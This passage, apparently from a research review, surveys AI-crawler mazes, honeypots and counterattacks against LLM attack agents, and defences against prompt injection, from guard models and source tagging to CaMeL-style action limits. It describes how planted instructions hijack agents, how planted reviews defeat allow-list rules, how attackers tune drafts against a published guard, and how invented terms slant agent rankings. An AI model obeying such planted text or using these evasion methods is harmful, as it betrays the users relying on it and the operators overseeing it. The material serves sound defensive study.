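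The experiment shows that several large crawlers will download a huge amount of worthless text, but not that this slows them down much. The site received a billion requests in five months, or about 6.7 million a day. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion AI crawler requests a day on its own network in early 2025, roughly 7,500 times as many.

### What a maze costs each side

A maze is a good weapon only if serving a page costs less than crawling it. Silvers's server answered in about 10 milliseconds, and a sample page in the logs was 23,392 bytes. Suppose that each response keeps one processor core busy for the full 10 milliseconds, that an hour of that core costs $0.05, and that outgoing traffic costs $0.01 per gigabyte. A million pages then take 2.78 core-hours and 23.4 gigabytes:

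owner's cost = 2.78 × $0.05 + 23.4 × $0.01 = $0.37

For the other side, Chan, a programmer who built a crawler to see how cheap the work had become, fetched a billion pages for about $462:

crawler's cost = $462 ÷ 1,000 = $0.46 per million pages

The two sides therefore pay about the same. The prices for processing and traffic are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the traffic price. At $0.09 per gigabyte, the owner would pay $2.24, nearly five times as much as the crawler's operator. Silvers avoided this expense because a supporter donated the computing and network capacity. The estimate leaves out what an AI company spends on storing and filtering the pages afterwards, which could be considerable. It also leaves out Nepenthes' slow delivery, which reduces the number of pages the owner serves but lets the crawler crawl other sites while it waits.

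Traps can cost a crawler's operator far more when a language model reads every page. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per page and $1 per million tokens, reading a million pages would cost $5,000. An agent working for one person might open only 20 pages before it stopped, which would cost 10 cents. These traps could therefore be expensive for a company that runs a model over everything it scrapes, but not for someone using a single agent.

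### Decoy servers that expose AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy that no honest visitor should need, so anyone who uses it is suspect. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of the research organisation Palisade adapted this old idea to find AI agents among the programs that constantly try to break into servers. They set up servers with deliberately weak remote logins on ten internet addresses and listed them in search engines that hackers use.

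The researchers planted instructions, such as one to enter a meaningless command, in the servers' welcome message, some files and the output of common commands. An ordinary attack program follows a script and can't respond to such instructions. A person could, so the researchers also measured response time. Their own test agents, built on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for someone reading and typing. If a visitor obeyed the first instruction, it received a second one to reveal its original instructions.

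The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents. Only three of the 14 also passed the speed test. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there were probably fewer separate attackers than detections.

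These figures are weak evidence that AI attackers were rare. An agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like any other bot. One that took a few seconds to reason would have failed the speed test, and both problems get worse as models improve.

A newer design avoids them by making the agent do something useful to itself. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release fake credentials only after the visitor completes a step such as writing a record of the change it wants to make. Models write such records in recognisably different ways. The researchers combined this evidence with any model name the agent gave, and identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also distinguished four harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, with 92% accuracy. The writing still helped identify the model when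 they told agents to give a false name.

A decoy can also be a fake password or key. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, ran small models against a mock service whose debugging page leaked a real key. With 20 attacks on each version of the service, the results were:

| Debugging page | Attackers that took the protected records | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
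| Closed | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 | 19 |

Fixing the leak prevented all the thefts, and the trap added only detection. In an earlier test, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real leak, and the agent ignored them, presumably because it already had what it needed. The models were much weaker than today's best, but the comparison is useful because few tests of traps include a version with the same repairs and no trap.

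### Counterattacks on AI attackers

Some defenders use planted instructions to disrupt an agent that is attacking them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, the best-known early system, which is built around decoys such as a file server that lets anyone log in. Mantis waits until a visitor has exploited the decoy, then adds an instruction to the server's reply, hidden from people but readable by a model. The instruction is written to look like the next step of the attack.

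The defender can either get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer, or lead it into a fake file system with endless folders. Each folder listing can contain thousands of names, which raises the attacker's bill because the model has to read them all.

Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of tests, and the attackers' success rate fell below 3%. Without Mantis, the attackers succeeded in at least six of ten runs in every setup. They were three open-source agents that used models from 2024, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the machines they attacked were very easy to break into. The tests also ended after 30 rounds, so they don't support the claim that agents stayed in the folders indefinitely.

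Later results are much less favourable. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (May 2026) tested decoys in which a language model imitates one of 16 web applications. The attackers included Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers compared a plain decoy with one designed to inject instructions and one designed to convince the attacker that the application was secure.

| Decoy's behaviour | Requests per attack | Attacker's cost ÷ decoy's cost | Attackers that detected the decoy |
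|---|---|---|---|
| Only imitates the application | 78.5 | 3.5 | 24% |
| Also injects instructions | 49.1 | 4.6 | 50% |
| Also claims to be secure | 101.9 | 3.4 | 45% |

The injections often failed and mainly helped attackers recognise the decoy. The ratio of attackers' spending to the decoy's running cost rose to 4.6, but the attacks were shorter, so attackers did not necessarily waste more money in total. The plain decoy seems better for most defenders. It kept attackers busy for more than twice as many requests as a simple rule-based decoy (30.7), and they spent on average 3.5 times as much as it cost to run.

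### Visitors caught by mistake

Search engines use crawlers too, and a site owner who traps one may lose readers. Aaron B presents logs showing Google's crawler in the maze as proof that even Google can't avoid it. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Nepenthes bars crawlers only from its download folders, not from the maze. If that was already true in early 2025, a crawler that obeyed every rule could still have entered the maze.

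Cloudflare says that its maze pages carry instructions against search indexing and that its software shows links to them only to suspected scrapers. Crawlers that respect a site's rules should ignore the links anyway. Herman, a blogger who built his own trap, marked its pages and links in a similar way to catch only bots that break the rules. He still does not run it on any project he cares about.

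Traps can also catch assistants working for ordinary users. Silvers counted 9,274 requests from a visitor labelled "OpenAI ChatGPT", which is separate from OpenAI's training and search crawlers. People's questions probably prompted most of these requests, and some of those people may have received invented facts about a company that does not exist. Cloudflare tries to limit this harm by filling its maze with real but irrelevant scientific facts.

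Mantis's designers argue that a visitor who exploits a decoy has shown malicious intent. Ghifiardi found an exception in one test, where a legitimate agent that already had the correct key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. An agent that tries whatever looks useful can behave like an intruder without anyone intending it. Ghifiardi therefore recommends mild, reversible responses, such as blocking that one visitor for 15 minutes. This seems right, and it counts strongly against any trap that retaliates automatically.

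### Crawlers that leave and owners who pay

When someone who claimed to run an AI company said that mazes were easy to avoid, Aaron B pointed to the millions of hits from crawlers that had not avoided them. The billion requests to Silvers's pages support that reply. But traffic rose when Silvers spread the pages over many subdomains, which crawlers may treat as separate sites, and this suggests that some crawlers limit how much they take from one site. Such a limit would cap the waste even if the crawler did not recognise the maze.

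Attacking agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and Reworr's team cites a test in which an agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't. A widely downloaded trap is therefore likely to lose much of its value once attackers have studied it.

A trap may overload its owner's server. Silvers's site handled peaks of about 1,500 requests a second, but Alibaba's crawler still overwhelmed it at one point. A trap can also make a site much larger. *WebMaze* (2026) adds decoy pages to real web applications to mislead AI-driven scanners, and its 12 test sites grew to between 6.4 and 60.9 times their original size in bytes. The makers of iocaine say their program significantly reduces the load from crawlers. That is plausible if its pages take less computing to produce than the real ones, but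 the saving disappears if an endless supply of links attracts enough extra visits.

Legal risk depends mainly on where the damage occurs. A maze is easier to defend legally because it stays on the owner's server and a crawler's operator can stop visiting at any time. But Nepenthes' website describes the program as deliberately malicious and warns people not to use it unless they are comfortable with that. An owner who installs it to harm AI companies would find it hard to claim later that any damage was accidental.

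Taking control of an attacker's computer is far riskier, because computer-misuse laws may forbid it even in response to an attack. The attacker may also have hijacked the computer from an innocent person. Mantis's designers acknowledge these legal and ethical problems. They ran their experiments only on isolated machines, and they offer the endless folders as a milder option. Two of them, Pasquini and Ateniese, also worked on *Say Shibboleth*, which calls such counterattacks "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

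## Tests of defences against text from unknown authors

An operator can suspend a user who keeps attacking its assistant, but a content author has no account to suspend and loses nothing when an attempt fails. The remaining defences act on the text or the assistant at each stage: the platform that hosts the text, the software that extracts it, the model that reads it and the program that carries out the model's tool calls.

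### Moderation by the hosting platform

A platform can delete a planted instruction before any assistant reads it and close the account that posted it, but its rules may not cover such instructions. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 platforms and found that all required sellers to make true claims about their own products, but none protected AI agents that read listings. The closest rules ban hidden text and keyword stuffing, which would cover white text on a white background but not a visible sentence written to steer an agent.

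Davidson and colleagues recommend an explicit ban on content engineered to steer or hijack an agent. They concede that checking every listing would be impractical, because a moderator would have to find out what an agent searches for after reading each one and what the search returns, so they suggest spot checks. Even a poorly enforced ban would give the platform grounds to remove a seller it catches.

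There seems to be no good figure for how many planted posts moderators remove. The attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) works only if a post stays up until a search engine indexes it, but the researchers did not test how long posts stay up. They expect posts to stay up longer on niche forums and personal blogs than in heavily moderated communities.

Moderation also doesn't address first-party content, which accounts for most of the planted instructions found in Common Crawl. Moderation deletes legitimate posts too. Most of the page text that matched Khodayari and colleagues' search phrases was harmless, so a platform that deleted every match would mostly delete tutorials, news and code samples.

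### Removing text that people cannot see

Extraction software can load a page as a browser would and pass on only what the browser displays. This removes code comments, metadata, one-pixel text and white text on white, all of which simpler extractors may let through. Khodayari and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of the benefit. Of their 15,387 instructions, 10,779 were in places that browsers never display, and 92% of those they could inspect in ordinary page elements were hidden. If that share holds for all 4,608 instructions in page elements, the software would remove

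(10,779 + 0.92 × 4,608) ÷ 15,387 = 98%

This is an upper estimate, like the 92% it is based on, and it describes what authors plant now. An author who learns that software removes hidden text can write the same instruction visibly, at the risk that a person notices it. Removing hidden text would also keep the assistant from reading image descriptions and collapsed sections that its user might want.

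Visible text can come from strangers too. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined plugins that add chatbots to websites. Many of these plugins automatically collect the site's visible text. The researchers sampled 100 online shops that used one popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews, and at 13 of those the chatbot could answer questions with details from the reviews.

The researchers therefore built a tool, UGCBuster, that separates text by who wrote it. It groups a page's text by position in the code, then uses a language model to look for signs of user posts, such as usernames and timestamps. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false positive, at about $0.05 per page. A shop can then keep reviews away from its chatbot, but the chatbot can no longer tell customers what other buyers thought.

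### Marking where text came from

Software can also let the text through and label its source, either by giving it the tool role or by putting tags around it. *When AI Meets the Web* tested both on a copy of a shop that sells water bottles. A comment planted on a product page was meant to make the chatbot search for a competing brand and show a customer the results. The researchers ran every setting ten times on each of 11 models, with three versions of the standing instructions. The averages below come from their published counts.

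| Where the software put the retrieved text | Attack success without tags | Attack success with tags |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the standing instructions | about 35% | 32% |
| In a user message | 35% | 29% |
| In a tool output | 9% | 8% |

The role made a large difference and the tags a small one, which varied by developer. With the text already in a tool output, tags cut successful attacks on OpenAI's models from 13 in 150 runs to 2, and all 13 had been on GPT-4.1 mini. On Google's models, successful attacks rose from 17 in 90 runs to 25, which could be chance. Panthi and colleagues found tags more useful, but they tested them on honest remarks by users, not on text from an attacker.

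Giving retrieved text the right role should barely reduce usefulness, because the model still receives all the text. But seven of the plugins inserted retrieved text as system messages, which gave a stranger's review the authority of the site's owner. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably too high for current models, but a plugin that mislabels text also undermines a newer model's training.

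### Rules in the standing instructions

Operators often add written rules about what the assistant may do. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tests such rules on TicketOracle, a fictional concert site whose assistant looks up events by fetching web addresses. The assistant runs on the site's server, so it can also reach an administration page that outsiders cannot. The rules list the permitted addresses and instruct the model to refuse all others.

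Without the rules, users who typed an attack into the chat succeeded at least sometimes against five of the seven models. With the rules, all four kinds of direct attack failed on every model. The researchers then planted a concert review claiming that the operator had added the administration page to the permitted list, and had an innocent user ask about the concert.

| Model | Planted review worked, no rules | Planted review worked, with rules |
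|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Five others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say that the rules amplified the attack on Llama. The comparison doesn't support this, because they had added text to the review to get around the rules, so the two columns show results for different attacks. The comparison does show that a rule can stop every direct attack in a test and still fail against a planted one. The ten trials for each model also took place within one conversation, so an early success or refusal may have influenced later trials.

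The rules failed on Llama because the model itself had to apply them, and the review led it to treat them as changed. Ordinary software that compared each address with the list would not have read the review. With such a list, though, the assistant can't open a useful new address until someone adds it.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that inspects what an agent reads and raises an alarm if it finds a planted instruction. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that browse the web, in two small versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. At each step, the guard receives the user's request, the text and structure of the page's code, and a screenshot, then classifies the page as malicious or harmless. It runs alongside the agent and took under 2.5 seconds per step, less than any agent tested, so it need not slow the agent down.

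Cao and colleagues trained WARD in three stages:

1. They used about 177,600 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless pages had an ordinary message inserted, so that the guard would not learn to treat every notice as an attack.
2. They added examples in which the planted text also addressed the guard and tried to influence its verdict.
3. They had a language model rewrite attacks until some got past the guard, then trained the guard on those.

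On sites it had not seen in training, the larger version caught 99.7% of attacks. It also caught every attack in four other benchmarks. When a GPT-4o agent carried out 802 harmless tasks, this version wrongly flagged 0.25% of steps and caused 0.25% of tasks to fail. The larger version of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, wrongly flagged 13.1% of steps and caused 7.9% of tasks to fail.

Even WARD's false alarm rate of 0.25% matters when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found a planted instruction on about one archived page in 124,000. A million such pages would contain about eight planted instructions, and a guard with WARD's rate would raise 2,500 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms would be wrong. That share should be much lower in an inbox or marketplace that attracts attackers. But if an operator asks users to judge each alarm, they may learn to dismiss alarms.

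Cao and colleagues also let an attacker revise its text after each failure. It hardly ever succeeded within five tries, but within ten it got past the guard's two versions in 3.1% and 5.6% of cases. A different attacker might do better, because this test used new sites but the same attack system that had helped to train the guard. A second test partly addresses that concern by using another team's attack system on 1,700 text tasks, such as answering questions and summarising. The attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 92% against two older defences, PromptArmor and Prompt Guard.

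### Training the model itself

Developers can also train the assistant's model to ignore planted instructions. They generate many examples in which text the assistant reads contains an instruction, and train the model to continue with its user's task. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, without other safeguards, 31.5% of attempted attacks on browser agents succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The models differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole improvement.

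Anthropic's section on these tests gives no figure for lost usefulness. Cao and colleagues argue that building safety into the agent can harm its performance. Gavish, a member of Google's AI security team, says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that training made Gemini more resistant without making it less efficient at routine work, but he gives no numbers. A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be less useful because it could not follow a setup guide when a user asked it to.

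Attack success rates also depend on who is attacking. In September Anthropic published results for Opus 5 against three levels of attack, the last two in coding tasks. It ran the coding tests with and without probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Attack on Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
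| Older automated attacker | 2.7% | 27 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| The same, with probes | 0.4% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger automated attacker | 90.9% | 40 of 40 within 200 attempts |
| The same, with probes | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the stronger attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which is more help than a real author would get. The figures also include some requests that a separate cybersecurity safeguard diverted to Opus 4.8, 57% of them in the test with the older attacker.

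The same diversion makes the results for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, harder to interpret. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, but every success came through requests diverted to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the safeguard had already diverted the requests it flagged as most suspicious, so the remaining attacks may have been weaker.

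### Many attempts at little cost

The probes blocked about four fifths of the stronger attacker's successes on Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario. An author needs only one attempt to work, and even a guard that catches 99% of attacks would have a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent drafts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, and safeguards lowered that only to 57.1%.

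People who repeatedly attack an assistant directly usually risk losing their accounts, because the operator can see their failed attempts, but a content author can make those attempts in private. Cao and colleagues have published WARD, so a content author can run it on their own computer, discard the drafts it flags and post only one that passes. WARD's 99.7% detection rate is a poor guide to whether it will catch that draft, because the author chose the draft after seeing WARD miss it. WARD also gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same input, so a text that passes once may pass for many users.

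Detection is still useful because it stops the crude instructions that make up most of what scans have found, and it makes an attack that works harder to write. An operator who discovers a text that got through can also update the guard for everyone.

### Limits on what an assistant may do

A defence does not have to recognise a planted instruction if software prevents the assistant from carrying it out. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one for planning and one for reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

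1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model reads the text and extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the fact with a record of where it came from and who may read it, which it uses to enforce limits on what the program can do with the fact.

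Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice in their latest email. An instruction planted in the email to forward the inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The email's author can still change a value that the program uses, such as the account number. The check on where the number came from then has to stop the payment or prompt the user.

In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a system using the model MiMo-v2.5 when those checks were off. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but many of the users' tasks also failed, which the researchers call a collapse in usefulness.

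*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) instead calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness comparatively modest, and says it blocks far more attacks on AgentDojo than source marking or tool filtering. The two descriptions may reflect different models and policies. Some loss seems unavoidable, because the planning model has to choose the steps before the text is read, and a strict check will also stop a legitimate payment to a new supplier. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects the loss to shrink as models get better at writing and planning programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a newer system, RANDORI, achieves nearly perfect security with no loss of usefulness. If that result holds outside the benchmark, it removes the main objection to this kind of defence.

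Some users ask an assistant to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains, and these requests would remain difficult to defend against. In two tests with the checks off, CaMeL's planning model responded to such a request by writing a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file, which undid the separation between planning and reading. CaMeL's guarantees also don't cover a related case, in which a document directs a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems leave the same few cases unsolved and concludes that tracking where data came from can't settle them, since the user has given the document's author the authority to choose the action.

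Operators can also limit actions without redesigning the assistant, as Saxton did with his check on tool calls. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. In September's browser tests, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would work against an author who adapted their attacks to it.

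### Why a slanted answer gets through

Limits on an assistant's actions still leave attackers one way to cause harm, which is to influence its answers, because an assistant must always be able to answer its user. Suppose someone asks for a hotel recommendation and CaMeL's program collects reviews, has the quarantined model compare them and displays the result. A dishonest review can change the recommendation without adding a step or sending data anywhere. The interpreter could prevent this only by refusing to show any answer that depends on outside text, which would also stop the assistant from comparing hotels.

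Davidson and colleagues describe an attack that influences an agent without giving it instructions and also gets around most other defences. A seller truthfully states that a product does not contain "blizyester", a substance the seller has invented, and plants web pages that link blizyester to disease. An agent that looks up the word may then rank competing products lower because they lack the same assurance. The listing contains no instruction for a guard to detect, and the user asked the agent to search the web and rank products.

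Teaching agents to distrust unfamiliar words would not help much. Davidson and colleagues tested whether eight models could tell invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a suspicious agent would often penalise legitimate new products. Recognising the trick may not be enough either, since in one case Claude Opus 4.8 called the planted search result fabricated and still moved the seller's product up.

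### Combining the defences

Large operators use several of these defences together. Gavish describes four kinds in Google Workspace, the company's email and office software:

- **Fixed rules** require the user's confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools can follow one another. Staff can change these through a settings update, so they are the quickest response to a new attack.
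- **Classifiers** look for attacks, and Google retrains them on new examples.
- **Checks by a language model** rely on written instructions, which staff revise as attacks change.
- **Training** makes Gemini itself more likely to ignore planted instructions.

Google finds new attacks through its own staff, automated attackers, payments to outside researchers and public reports. It catalogues each one, generates variants and uses them to update its defences. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each change. This approach suits attacks by unknown authors because Google can block a technique without knowing who invented it, but someone has to discover the technique first. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the combined defences work, and he does not expect Google ever to finish this work.

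Another layer of defence helps less if it fails on the same texts as the existing ones. In Anthropic's September figures for the stronger coding attacker, probes removed 80% of the successful attempts on Opus 5 but only 19% of those on Claude Sonnet 5, where the attack success rate fell from 19.5% to 15.8%. Sonnet 5 was already resisting most of the attacks, and the ones that still worked were probably subtle enough to get past the probes too. An operator with a resistant model may therefore gain more from a fixed limit on actions than from another detector, because the limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack.
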